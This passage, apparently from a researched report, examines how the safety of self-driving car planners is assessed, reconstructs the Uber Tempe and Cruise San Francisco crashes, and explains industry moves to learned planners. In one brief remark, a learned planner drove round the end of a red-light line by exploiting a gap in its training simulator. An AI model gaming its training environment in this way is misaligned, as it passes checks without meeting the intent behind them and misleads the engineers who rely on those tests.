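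Hand-coded planners face the same calculation, but their developers may have more evidence to bring to it. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, calculated how much such prior evidence is worth. They assumed that an assessor has a confidence *θ*, before any road test, that the car meets an engineering target of *ε* deaths per mile. The assessor knows almost nothing else, so they made the most pessimistic assumptions consistent with that confidence. For 95 per cent confidence in a looser limit *p*, the miles needed without a death come to approximately

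$$n \approx \frac{1}{p-\varepsilon}\,\ln\!\left(19\cdot\frac{1-\theta}{\theta}\right)$$

The 19 is 0.95 divided by 0.05. In the example, *p* is the human death rate and *ε* is a hundredth of that rate. An assessor who starts 90 per cent confident needs 69 million miles instead of RAND's 275 million, while one who starts 10 per cent confident needs 476 million.

Readable code could raise the starting confidence, but probably not to 90 per cent by itself, because the confidence has to cover the whole car, including perception. Boss nearly hit a wall because of a perception error. Zhao and colleagues suggest that that much confidence might come from a simple safety subsystem that uses no machine learning, such as one that stops the car. Developers can add one to a learned planner too.

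### When the software changes

These figures apply to one version of the software. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) states that test results support a reliability claim only if they come from the same version. Developers keep updating their software while they collect hundreds of millions of miles, so they need a way to decide how much of the old evidence still counts.

Zhao and colleagues also calculated how much further driving a new version needs. In their example, the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough to support the claim about the human death rate. The further driving needed depends on how confident the assessor is that the new version is no worse than the old one.

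| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | about 19 million |
| 80% | about 170 million |

At 80 per cent, the new version needs more miles than the old one did, because the assessor had strong independent reasons to trust the old version but knows only how the new one probably compares with it. Extra miles on the old version help only up to a point. If it drives a very long distance without a death, it must be exceptionally safe, so the remaining doubt that the new version is worse matters more.

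A change of operating domain has a similar effect. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) models a car that moves from winter to summer driving in the same city. In its example, the assessor was 90 per cent confident that summer was no more dangerous than winter, yet 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure replaced only about 120 summer ones.

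Retraining a network may weaken the evidence from earlier tests more than editing a hand-coded planner does, and the table shows why. If an engineer rewrites only the rule for U-turns, a line-by-line comparison of the code justifies nearly 100 per cent confidence that earlier results still hold wherever that rule doesn't run. Retraining can alter every weight, so developers have to measure how the planner's behaviour changed.

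However, a small code change can have wide effects, as with the cost weight for the left turn. Developers of a learned planner can run the old and new networks on millions of recorded scenes and study every scene where the paths differ. They might find that retraining changed the planner's behaviour in very few scenes, perhaps fewer than a new cost weight would affect. But this test covers only the recorded scenes, whereas comparing code line by line shows that behaviour is unchanged in every scene where the changed code doesn't run.

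On balance, retraining a learned planner weakens earlier safety evidence more than a local code change does, but many changes to hand-coded planners aren't local. Cars with either kind of planner also use neural networks for perception, and retraining those networks puts the evidence for the whole car in doubt.

### Rare events

Ordinary miles provide almost no information about serious crashes, because nothing dangerous happens in them. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, argue that this is a problem for training as well as testing. Reinforcement learning improves a planner by estimating which small changes to the network would raise its reward. If only a share *ρ* of the samples contains useful information about safety, then, under a simplifying assumption, including the ordinary samples makes the estimate noisier:

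$$\sigma^2_{\text{all samples}} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\,\sigma^2_{\text{critical samples}}$$

Here *σ*² is the variance, a measure of noise. If one sample in a million is critical, the variance is at least a million times higher than it would be if developers used only the critical ones. They would need a million times as many samples to offset the added variance.

One remedy is to concentrate on dangerous moments, but developers first have to define them. Liu and Feng point out that the definition can't include only crashes, because the planner also has to learn from near misses in which it did the right thing.

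Testers can concentrate on danger too, by splitting the crash rate into scenarios:

$$\text{crash rate} = \sum_{s} \big(\text{how often scenario } s \text{ occurs}\big) \times \big(\text{chance of a crash in } s\big)$$

Suppose another car cuts in dangerously once every 100,000 miles, and the planner crashes in one cut-in out of 1,000. On the road, testers would see one such crash in 100 million miles. In a simulator, they can start every run with a cut-in, see one crash in 1,000 runs, and divide that rate by 100,000 to get the crash rate per mile. This method is called importance sampling.

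But the estimate depends on the assumed frequency of cut-ins. If they actually happen every 30,000 miles, the true crash rate is more than three times the estimate. The estimate also leaves out any scenario that nobody thought of, however dangerous. Liu and Feng also warn that the noise in importance sampling can grow exponentially with the number of things that vary, such as weather, road layout and the behaviour of each other driver. Most uses have therefore been in simple scenes.

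Developers nevertheless prefer scenario tests to accumulating road miles, because they cost less and put fewer people at risk. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) object in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* that nobody has a sound rule for when to stop testing. A company can test every scenario on its list and still not know the chance of a crash on the next trip.

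They also question whether hunting for difficult scenarios is always the fastest way to improve safety. A study of large IBM systems found that more than 60 per cent of the software faults each caused a failure only once in 5,000 years of operation, on average. Fixing 100 of these would prevent one failure every 50 years. Fixing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent ten times as many, and ordinary driving is a good way to find such faults. In the models that Zhao and colleagues built, neither method was better in all circumstances.

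### Does the simulator match the road?

Waymo reports tens of billions of simulated miles, more than the 11 billion that RAND's test requires. But simulated miles could count toward that test only if simulation produced the same failures as real driving. According to Zhao and colleagues, as of 2025 there was no rigorous way to measure a simulator's realism and convert the result into a level of risk.

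To check a simulator's predicted death rate directly, developers would need to drive the hundreds of millions of real miles that the simulator was meant to replace. They can instead compare common events in the simulator and on real roads, such as hard braking or the gaps drivers accept when merging. A good match is useful evidence, but it doesn't show that simulated pedestrians behave realistically in the last second before a collision.

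Learned planners pose an extra problem for testing because they can learn to exploit flaws in the simulator they train in. The Tartu planner that drove round the end of a red-light line was exploiting a gap in its training simulator, which its developers noticed when they ran the planner in a different simulator. A hand-coded planner can also end up tuned to a simulator, but its engineers would have to code a detour like that themselves.

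Simulation also affects how developers interpret road tests. When a safety driver brakes, nobody can observe what the car would have done, so the company simulates it. In its first large release of crash data (Schwall and colleagues, 2020, *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*), Waymo reported 47 collisions and other contacts in 6.1 million miles with safety drivers. Of these, 29 happened only in simulations of what would have happened if the driver had not taken over. Including them was more honest, but most of the count then depended on Waymo's model of how the car and other people would have moved.

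Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, note that such reconstructions depend on the model and may not be definitive. They also show that the detail in the records matters. In their example, a safety monitor makes 50,000 decisions and gets four wrong, two of them false alarms and two missed dangers. A log that records only "four errors" doesn't show how many were missed dangers. Salako and Muhammad found that assessors who use such a log cautiously can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

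### How Waymo decides that it is ready

Waymo uses several of these methods together. In 2020 it described a process for examining the hardware, the driving behaviour and the company's operations separately, and then combining the results with engineering judgement for each operating domain. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò and colleagues, 2025), a Waymo paper, sets out criteria for approving a new software release, including predicted collision risk, compliance with traffic rules, and performance in collision-avoidance tests.

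Waymo's collision-avoidance tests put the car in situations where another road user does something dangerous and the car has to react quickly. Waymo takes the scenarios from human crash records, its own driving and expert suggestions, and runs them in simulation and on test tracks. It compares the results with a model of a human driver who is sober and always looking at the danger. This is a stricter benchmark than average human driving, because some drivers are drunk or looking at a phone. But the tests cover only conflicts that somebody else starts, so Waymo needs other evidence that its planner doesn't start them.

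Waymo looks for bad driving in closed-loop simulation and records from the road, and in 2026 it described an automated "Critic" that searches both. The company says that without a good critic, the driving system would risk "grading its own homework". The Critic makes the review more independent of the planner, but Waymo built and tuned both, so to an outsider the company is still evaluating itself.

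Outsiders can read the methods and judge whether they make sense. They can also check some crash data, because US rules require companies to report certain crashes to NHTSA, and researchers have compared Waymo's crash rates with those of human drivers. They can't rerun the simulations, see the full set of scenarios, or find out how narrowly a release passed. The evidence they can check is therefore mostly about software already on the road, and they can't verify the test results behind a decision to release a new version.

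### Koopman's objection to averages

Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who led the drafting of UL 4600, argues that a company could overcome all these problems, prove that its cars kill fewer people per mile than human drivers do, and still not have acceptably safe cars. He makes this case in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2022) and in later work with the law professor William Widen.

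One of his objections is that an average can hide a transfer of risk. Suppose human drivers in a city kill 60 vehicle occupants and 40 pedestrians over some distance, and driverless cars would kill 30 occupants and 55 pedestrians over the same distance. Total deaths would fall by 15 per cent, but pedestrian deaths would rise by more than a third, even though the pedestrians did not choose to use the cars.

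Koopman also objects that a good average safety record doesn't excuse negligent driving. If a person runs a red light and kills somebody, a court doesn't acquit them because they had driven safely for 20 years. Koopman and Widen want the law to hold a computer driver to the same duty of care as a human, with the manufacturer responsible. Regulators already order recalls for specific dangerous defects without asking whether the car model has a worse crash record than other cars.

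The main reply is that waiting for a safer system also leads to deaths. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND compared allowing driverless cars once they were 10 per cent safer than human drivers with waiting until they were 75 or 90 per cent safer. In most of their scenarios the earlier start saved more lives, in some cases hundreds of thousands more over several decades, partly because the cars improved faster once they were in use. But the comparison assumes that somebody can tell when the cars are 10 per cent safer, which Kalra had earlier calculated would take billions of miles of driving.

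Supporters of averages can also answer the point about pedestrians by reporting each group separately. Injuries are common enough for this to work, but it is much harder for deaths. Pedestrians are roughly a fifth of the people killed on US roads. Showing that a car kills no more pedestrians per mile than human drivers do therefore takes about five times the distance needed for deaths overall, or nearly 1.4 billion miles without a pedestrian death.

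Driving more test miles doesn't resolve the objection about negligence, because it concerns how the car behaves in a particular situation. A developer with a hand-coded planner can point to the rule for red lights, although perception might still miss the light. A developer with a learned planner can test thousands of red lights and report how often the car stopped. If it ran two of them, Koopman would want to know why, and a low overall crash rate wouldn't explain those failures.

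## Did hand-coded decisions prevent serious crashes?

When a car with a hand-coded planner fails, its developer can look for the rule responsible. Finding that rule helps explain a crash, but prevents one only if somebody finds it in time. Investigators have described the decisions behind two serious crashes in enough detail to check whether anybody found the bad rules beforehand. In March 2018, a test car run by the ride-hailing company Uber killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. In October 2023, a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged an injured pedestrian along a street in San Francisco.

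### The last six seconds in Tempe

Uber had fitted its own driving system to a Volvo XC90, and an operator sat at the wheel to supervise it. Shortly before 10 pm on 18 March, the car was travelling at about 44 mph when a woman pushing a bicycle walked across the road, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the software's actions from the car's records. The table is based on the agency's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

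| Seconds before impact | The software's label for her | Its prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Driving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Next lane and stationary, alternating |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Riding along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
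| 1.2 | Bicycle | Moving into the car's path |

The labels were perception errors, but the predictions also depended on rules described in the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*. The software gave each kind of object a typical goal. For example, it predicted that a vehicle in a lane would continue along that lane. An "other" object had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary. The software also used an object's earlier positions, but ignored them whenever the label changed.

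This last rule caused much of the failure. Someone six metres from the car's lane and walking towards it at 1.4 metres per second will reach it in a little over four seconds. Software can calculate that from two positions a second apart, but not from one. Each new label left the software with a single position, so it lost the evidence that the woman was crossing. Even labelling her consistently as a pedestrian would have only partly protected her, because the software assigned no goal of crossing the road to pedestrians away from a crosswalk and could predict a crossing only from their movement.

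At 1.5 seconds the software planned to steer to the right of her. By 1.2 seconds only an emergency manoeuvre could avoid her. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency the software held back its braking for one second, which Uber called "action suppression". The delay was meant to give the software time to check that the danger was real and look for another path, or the operator time to take over. The software did not alert the operator when the delay began.

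After the delay, the car would brake if braking within the limits could still prevent a collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow gently, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a crash less severe. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph, and braked after the crash.

The one-second delay looks like the worst of these rules, but removing it alone would have achieved little. At 5 m/s³, braking takes 1.4 seconds to build up to 7 m/s². If the car had started braking at once from 43 mph (19.3 m/s), its speed after 1.2 seconds would have been roughly

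$$v = v_0 - \tfrac{1}{2}\,j\,t^2 = 19.3 - \tfrac{1}{2}\times 5 \times 1.2^2 = 15.7 \text{ m/s}$$

or 35 mph. Lifting the limits but keeping the delay would have left 0.2 seconds, enough to lose about 4 mph. Uber later scrapped the delay and raised the build-up limit to 20 m/s³. With both changes, and braking still capped at 7 m/s², the same kind of rough calculation gives an impact at about 27 mph, and the extra time might have let her get clear. So an engineer who reviewed either rule alone could have concluded, correctly, that changing it made little difference here.

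### Supervision and safety management

Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking could detect pedestrians, but the car switched it off whenever Uber's system was driving, because Volvo's and Uber's radars used the same frequencies and the brakes couldn't prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo simulated the crash with 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed perfect sensors, but a British test centre, Thatcham Research, recreated the crash on a track with a dummy and found that the standard car either stopped in time or slowed significantly.

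The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and looked up one second before it. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

The NTSB listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of operators among the contributing causes. Five months before the crash, the company had cut the number of people in each car from two to one. It had cameras pointing at its operators but rarely checked the recordings. It also had no safety division and gave the duties of a safety manager to its head of operations.

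The Tempe crash is an imperfect test of hand-coded planning, since a watchful operator would probably have saved the woman's life whatever the software did. But the braking rules and the human supervision were part of the same design. Uber's engineers let the software hold back from braking because they expected the operator to act, and the company did little to make sure the operator was watching.

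### Why the Cruise car moved again

On 2 October 2023, a Cruise car with nobody on board was waiting at a red light beside a Nissan with a human driver. After the light changed, a woman entered the crosswalk on the far side of the junction, against the pedestrian signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her and threw her in front of the Cruise car, which ran over her and stopped. It then drove on, dragging her about 20 feet (six metres) before its final stop. She survived with severe injuries.

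Cruise (2024) published two investigations it had commissioned. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined the company's dealings with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent wrote a technical annex on the causes of the crash.

The car had tracked the woman for more than half a minute. It sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph as she crossed its lane, because its model correctly predicted that she would be out of the lane by the time it arrived. The software's predicted paths for her and the Nissan then became consistent with a collision between them. However, it checked only whether either path would cross the car's own, not what would happen if the Nissan hit her.

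The Nissan struck her 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did. Exponent concluded that the second collision might have been unavoidable even if the car had reacted to the first. A human driver probably could not have stopped in time, because people take two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, and braking from that speed takes another 1.1 to 1.2. But a computer that started braking within a second of the first collision would have stopped with about 0.7 seconds to spare. The Cruise car sent its first braking command 0.25 seconds before impact, when it detected something in the road ahead. By then it was tracking the woman only intermittently.

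The dragging had a separate cause. When the car detected a collision, its software estimated where the car had been hit and chose a response accordingly. If it judged the impact severe, the car made an emergency stop and stayed where it was. After a milder impact, it performed an "outermost lane stop", pulling over to get clear of traffic.

The software located the impact using the object's last tracked position. Just before the collision the woman lay so close to the car that its lidar could detect only one raised leg, bent towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and classed the collision as a side impact, which called for the milder response. Exponent identified this classification as the root cause of the car's second movement.

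An error in Cruise's map also contributed. Because the car was already in the outermost lane, an outermost lane stop should have required no further movement. But the map had the edge of the lane wrong, so the software didn't accept the car's position as a place to stop. The car waited about a twentieth of a second and moved off, reaching 7.7 mph.

The car stopped because the pedestrian's body was holding back a wheel, and the mismatch in wheel speeds triggered a readable rule that Cruise had written for mechanical faults. No part of the software recognized that she was underneath. The rule still limited the harm, because the car might otherwise have gone on for up to 100 feet (Koopman, 2024, *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*).

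Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over. Koopman argues that the car should not have moved without their approval. The companion paper, *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), adds that waiting for remote confirmation could have avoided the dragging entirely. Developers could have written that rule without improving the car's perception, as long as they recognized that perception is unreliable just after a crash.

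### How much was hand-coded?

Neither company published its code, so the case for calling these decisions hand-coded rests on how investigators described them.

| Decision | What the evidence establishes |
|---|---|
| Uber: drop earlier positions when the label changes | A design rule, which Uber later replaced |
| Uber: wait one second, and limit the braking | Rules with fixed numbers, which Uber explained and later changed |
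| Uber: plan a path to the right of the object | Method unknown |
| Cruise: speed up while the woman crossed | Relied on a learned prediction; the planner's part is unknown |
| Cruise: class the collision as a side impact | A calculation from tracked positions; details withheld |
| Cruise: pull over after a side impact | Very probably a written rule, with documented criteria |

The evidence is strongest for Uber's braking rules. Uber told investigators that it had introduced the delay because false alarms might make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. The evidence on Cruise is weaker. Exponent describes the prediction model as "end-to-end deep learning-based", but Cruise blacked out most of the section on planning, so the car's behaviour before the impact provides little evidence for or against hand-coded planning. Its response after the impact is a better test, because Exponent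 reviewed documents that set out the parameters for that response and the reasons for the pullover criteria.

Exponent also depended on Cruise for its data and had too little time to evaluate every relevant part of the design. Stanford CIS (2024), a law school centre, notes that the annex is heavily redacted and that Exponent is known for working with defendants. Still, Exponent's main finding embarrassed its client, and Koopman used the same material to criticise Cruise further.

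### Explaining a crash and foreseeing one

In both cases investigators could identify the rule that had failed. Uber's records contained the label, the predicted path and the plan at each moment, and the NTSB could compare them with the rules. This was partly due to the modular design, because a learned planner behind the same perception system would have left the same record of labels. But investigators would not have found a one-second rule in a learned planner. They would have known that the network kept the car moving, and would have had to vary its inputs to find out why.

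Engineers could also change the rules directly. Uber changed its software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and to include crossing the road among the possible goals of pedestrians who weren't at a crosswalk. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles five weeks after its crash. According to NHTSA, the company described a defect that could make the car pull over "instead of remaining stationary" after hitting a pedestrian who was low on the ground. Cruise says it updated the software to address the underlying issues.

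The effect of these repairs is harder to judge. Uber ran the Tempe data through a later version of its software and reported that the car would have braked more than four seconds before the impact. But that version also labelled the woman correctly from 88 metres away, so better perception may account for much of the improvement. Uber also said that removing the delay had not caused more false alarms. But at the time it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop, while the Tempe car had been allowed to drive at 45 mph, a speed at which needless hard braking is more dangerous.

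Readable rules were not enough to prevent the crashes. Uber's staff knew about the hazard in Tempe. Operators told the NTSB that they routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks, and their training included dummies that did the same. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. Yet the software did not include crossing away from a crosswalk among the goals it could assign to pedestrians, and apparently nobody asked what would happen to a pedestrian if the software kept changing how it labeled them.

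At Cruise the exact sequence was much rarer. Koopman reports that staff described the idea of tracking a pedestrian through such an impact as "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". The Nissan's part in the crash was hard to foresee, but engineers didn't have to foresee it to ask what the car should do if it had hit somebody and was wrong about where. The software already handled a similar uncertainty by treating anything that wasn't a vehicle or other large object as a possible person, so the car could respond safely even if it was unsure what it had hit. It had no equivalent protection if it misjudged the location of the impact.

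A simplified count shows how a careful review can miss this. The impact can be at the front, rear, left or right, so a reviewer has four cases to check if the software always locates it correctly. If the software might report any of the four sides, whichever was actually hit, there are 16 combinations, and allowing for a right or wrong map makes 32. A reviewer could check all 32 in an afternoon, but one who trusted both the software's judgement and the map would list only the first four. The San Francisco crash was among the other 28, and investigators had to explain only that case afterwards.

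Exponent found no evidence of hardware failures or software faults that could have contributed to the crash. Tracing requirements to code, as ISO 26262 requires, would therefore probably not have caught the problem. The design was inadequate, and ISO 21448 covers hazards of that kind.

Defenders of hand-coded planners can reply that both companies could have found these rules by reading their own code. A reviewer can question a rule like "drop the earlier positions when the label changes" without any crash data, and a learned planner contains no such sentence. This advantage depends on somebody having the job of questioning the rules, and Uber had no dedicated safety manager. The two crashes also aren't evidence of how often readable rules worked, because when a reviewer corrects a rule in time, there is no crash to investigate.

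### Who could read the rules

In both cases regulators had little evidence they could examine for themselves. Arizona did not require Uber to apply for approval to test with an operator on board. The NTSB said the state's insufficient oversight contributed to the crash, and recommended that a group of experts evaluate testing applications before a permit is granted.

California required permits, and Cruise held them. The day after its crash, the company briefed the state's Department of Motor Vehicles and other authorities. More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging by then, but the company did not point it out in its initial meetings with regulators. It relied on a video to show it, and connection problems probably kept some officials from seeing the video properly. The department said it learned of the dragging from another agency. It suspended Cruise's driverless permit three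 weeks after the briefing.

Quinn Emanuel found no proof that Cruise had meant to mislead anyone, but the law firm was working for Cruise and General Motors and did not interview the regulators. The investigation was made public, though Cruise removed much of the technical detail from Exponent's annex as confidential business information. Engineers outside the company can read that the software ranked a side impact below a frontal one, but they can't check the rule it used.

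## Why did developers move to learned planners?

Companies that replaced their hand-coded planners mostly cited engineering effort and the quality of the driving, and rarely mentioned crashes like those in Tempe and San Francisco. One complaint was that the rules had become unmanageable. Hu, the Motional engineer, writes that rules "conflict and interact in unforeseen ways" as a system grows. A planner with 100 rules has 4,950 pairs that might conflict, and one with 300 has 44,850. Most of those pairs never apply at the same moment, but engineers have to find the ones that do, and each new city can add more.

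In 2023, Dauner and colleagues found that PDM-Closed, a hand-coded planner, beat every learned planner they tried on nuPlan, a public benchmark. One company already had a learned planner on the road by then and Tesla was about to follow, so public tests can't explain the move. Companies could reasonably discount the result because nuPlan's scenes last 15 seconds, PDM-Closed did well on them without ever changing lanes, and the score doesn't measure how much work a planner needs before it can drive in another city.

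### Woven Planet's planner in San Francisco

Woven Planet, the Toyota subsidiary that had bought Lyft's self-driving group, moved to a learned planner early. In *Deploying a Machine-Learned Planner for Autonomous Vehicles in San Francisco*, Niendorf and Agon (2021) report that a learned planner had become the default on the company's test cars in San Francisco and Palo Alto. The cars kept their separate perception system and map. A single network turned information from both into a trajectory, which a small layer of rules could correct. For example, if the network chose to stop too close to a red light, the rules enforced a minimum distance.

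In Niendorf and Agon's best example, an early version of the network cut across the inner lane boundary on turns and left the road. The team suspected that its recordings contained too few turns, so it added a data set of them, and the car then stayed in its lane. With a hand-coded planner, somebody would have had to rewrite the turning code or retune a weight. The team later treated the episode as a "playbook" for other problems.

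Developers still had to evaluate the learned planner. Niendorf and Agon say that building the system to do this can be as hard as building the driving system itself, partly because some dangerous events happen only once in several thousand miles. Their account shows that a learned planner could handle a difficult city with safety drivers on board, but they don't report how often those drivers had to take over or how the planner compared with the one it replaced.

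### Tesla removes its driving code

Tesla made the most visible change, in a driver-assistance system called Full Self-Driving (FSD), which the driver must supervise. In early 2024 it began sending customers version 12, in which one network handled city streets. The network replaced more than 300,000 lines of C++ code, according to the release notes quoted in Electrek's *Tesla finally releases FSD v12, its last hope for self-driving*. Fortune (2025) reported that highway driving kept its hand-written commands until the end of September 2024.

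When Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, demonstrated the new version before its release, he stressed that it contained no line of code about roundabouts. At one stop sign, the car slowed down but rolled over the painted line without stopping. According to InsideEVs, Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, remarked that only 0.5 per cent of human drivers come to a complete stop at stop signs. A network that learns from ordinary drivers will pick up the habit of rolling through, unless its developers favour the rare recordings of drivers who stop or penalise rolling through. In a hand-coded planner, the rule for stop signs includes a complete stop from the beginning.

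Elluswamy (2025), *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, a conference talk, gives the fullest account of why Tesla changed. Elluswamy says the main problem was that "codifying human values is really difficult". In his first example, a car can brake for an obstacle early and gently or late and hard, and which one passengers prefer depends on the speed and the situation. He then shows a Tesla on a two-way road with a large puddle in its lane. With a clear view far ahead and nothing coming, the car goes round the puddle on the wrong side of the road.

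A cost function can produce this behaviour, but only after several attempts. If an engineer sets the cost of driving through a puddle at 5 and the cost of using the oncoming lane at 20, the car drives through every puddle. If the engineer lowers the second cost to 4, the car avoids puddles by crossing into the oncoming lane, even just before a blind bend. So the cost of crossing has to depend on how far the car can see. The cost of the puddle should also depend on its depth, which the perception system may not provide. Elluswamy claims that driving consists largely of such trade-offs, which he calls "mini-trolley problems" in a post quoted in Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*.

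In one video, a Tesla waits for the last of a group of chickens to cross the road. In another, it backs up and goes around geese that are standing still. To handle these cases, a modular system would need a format for perception to tell the planner what a bird intends to do. Elluswamy also says that engineers know how long a network will take to react, because it does about the same amount of arithmetic every time, whereas code with many branches takes longer in some situations than in others.

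He is frank about the size of the learning problem. Wallstreetcn's *Tesla's AI Head Reveals for the First Time the Methodology Behind FSD* (2025) reproduces his estimate of what the network receives from seven cameras, each taking 36 five-megapixel images a second, over 30 seconds. If the network treats each 5-by-5-pixel patch as one input, the cameras alone supply

$$\frac{7 \times 36 \times 5{,}000{,}000 \times 30}{25} \approx 1.5 \text{ billion inputs}$$

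Maps, sound and the car's own motion bring the total to about two billion inputs by his estimate. The network has to turn these into two outputs, steering and acceleration. With so many inputs, it could easily learn to brake because of something irrelevant, such as shaking tree branches, which is the causal confusion that de Haan and colleagues described. Tesla relies on a large and varied set of data to prevent this. Its customers' cars together drive the equivalent of 500 years every day, and software picks out the unusual moments for training. More data helps only if it includes cases in which branches shake and nobody brakes.

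Seven months later, in *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, Elluswamy (2026) argued that modular systems have a low "ceiling" on their performance and that fixing one thing in them breaks another. As evidence that the network generalises, he showed videos from China, including one of a car reversing a long way along a mountain road to let another vehicle pass. He said Tesla had trained the first version it released there on no Chinese data. Tesla chose the videos, and a customer sat behind the wheel ready to take over, so they can't show how often the system fails. But a planner that depended on separate rules for each country would have had trouble driving on those roads.

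At the time of that talk, 1.3 million cars had FSD and a driver to supervise it. In January 2026, Tesla had also begun carrying passengers in Austin without an employee in the car, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Monitors Begin in Austin* (2026). In March, Electrek's *Tesla expands unsupervised ‘Robotaxi’ area in Austin* (2026) counted between four and eight such cars, which Tesla staff still supervised remotely. The service later spread to Houston and Dallas. By early September it had covered a million miles without monitors in the cars, up from 380,000 in late July, according to James's *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (2026).

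### Wayve and Motional

Wayve was founded on the idea of learned driving, so it had no hand-coded planner to replace. It trains one model for the whole driving task and argues that such a model adapts more easily to new cities and conditions. Investors gave the company a billion dollars in 2024. Tesla, a much larger company, switched to a similar approach in 2023. Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, recalled that when he met Musk a couple of years earlier, Musk "didn't believe end-to-end learning was going to work" (Fortune, 2025).

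Expanding to new cities was also Motional's main commercial reason for switching to a learned planner. Kannan told Tech Brew that human driving follows patterns, so what a network learns in Las Vegas also applies in Pittsburgh or London. He acknowledged local differences such as the "Pittsburgh left", in which a driver turning left goes as soon as the light turns green, ahead of the oncoming traffic. A learned planner can pick up customs that nobody wrote down, but its developers may not want a driverless car to follow this one.

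Motional kept more structure than Tesla did. Its design starts with a network called PredictNet, which the company had built to forecast what other road users will do. Hu describes three steps:

1. PredictNet turns the scene into a set of numbers that capture how the road users and the road relate to one another.
2. It proposes a small set of paths, and a separate generator based on conventional optimisation adds more.
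3. Another network ranks all the paths for safety, comfort and resemblance to human driving.

This is the same method of generating candidates and scoring them that Boss and PDM-Closed used, except that networks do most of the generating and all of the scoring. Motional's step from a hand-coded planner to a learned one was therefore smaller than its talk of a "fully end-to-end" future suggests.

Motional also had to deal with compounding error. It trained the planner over several simulated steps at a time, so that the training included situations caused by the planner's own mistakes. A naive implementation multiplied the computing needed by more than ten, and Hu says engineering work then reduced it by a factor of more than eight. Motional had paused its commercial service while it made the change, so Hu and Kannan had no results from paying passengers to support the reasons they gave in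 2025.

### EMMA, a single network that Waymo didn't deploy

Waymo has tried the single-network design and published its reasons for holding back. *EMMA* (Hwang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a research model of the same name built on Gemini, Google's large language model, which can also interpret images. EMMA receives video from cameras around the car, a command such as "turn left", and the car's recent positions as text. It outputs the car's future path, also as text. In one example, the car is moving at about four metres per second, and EMMA outputs 25 pairs of coordinates covering the next five seconds. The last pair puts the car 31.83 metres ahead and 0.22 metres to the side.

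EMMA can also write out its reasoning first. It describes the weather and the road, lists important objects with their coordinates, notes what each might do, and picks one of 12 summary decisions, such as "Keep speed, then brake." Gemini is an attractive starting point because it was trained on far more than driving records, so it may recognise a scene that no Waymo car has recorded.

EMMA had the best planning results on nuScenes, a public benchmark. These results are weak evidence of good driving because the test is open-loop, and Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that a model can solve many of its scenes by extending the car's past movement. EMMA receives that movement as an input, so it could have the copycat problem.

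Hwang and colleagues list several obstacles to using EMMA in a car. It can't use lidar or radar. It considers at most four video frames, which is too few to keep track of a cyclist who has passed behind a van. It is also slow. A version sped up partly by leaving out the written reasons made three decisions a second, so a car at 30 mph would travel about 4.5 metres between decisions. Closed-loop testing takes a lot of computation because the simulator has to generate realistic camera images, whereas a planner with separate perception needs only a list of boxes.

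The remaining obstacle is checking EMMA's decisions. EMMA can produce a path without first identifying any objects. It can also output a list of the objects and an explanation, but Hwang and colleagues write that there is "no guarantee" that these outputs agree with the path. Elluswamy makes a stronger claim for Tesla's network, saying that engineers can prompt it for objects, a 3D model of the scene or a plain-language explanation, and that this gives "some guarantees" about safety. Such outputs surely help engineers find out what went wrong. They are less useful as evidence of safety, because a network could correctly identify that the road is blocked and still steer into the blockage.

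Faster chips and better models could remove the limits on speed and memory, but faster chips would not help with the checking problem. Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, told Understanding AI that a design like EMMA makes it easy to get started but is "wildly inadequate to go to full autonomy safely and at scale".

### The Waymo Foundation Model

The system Waymo does use also has a learned planner. Waymo wrote in *Behind the Innovation* in October 2024 that a new family of models was improving how its cars interpret scenes and generate driving plans. It described the design in more detail in December 2025. It has not said when a learned model took over from the older planner in choosing the car's path.

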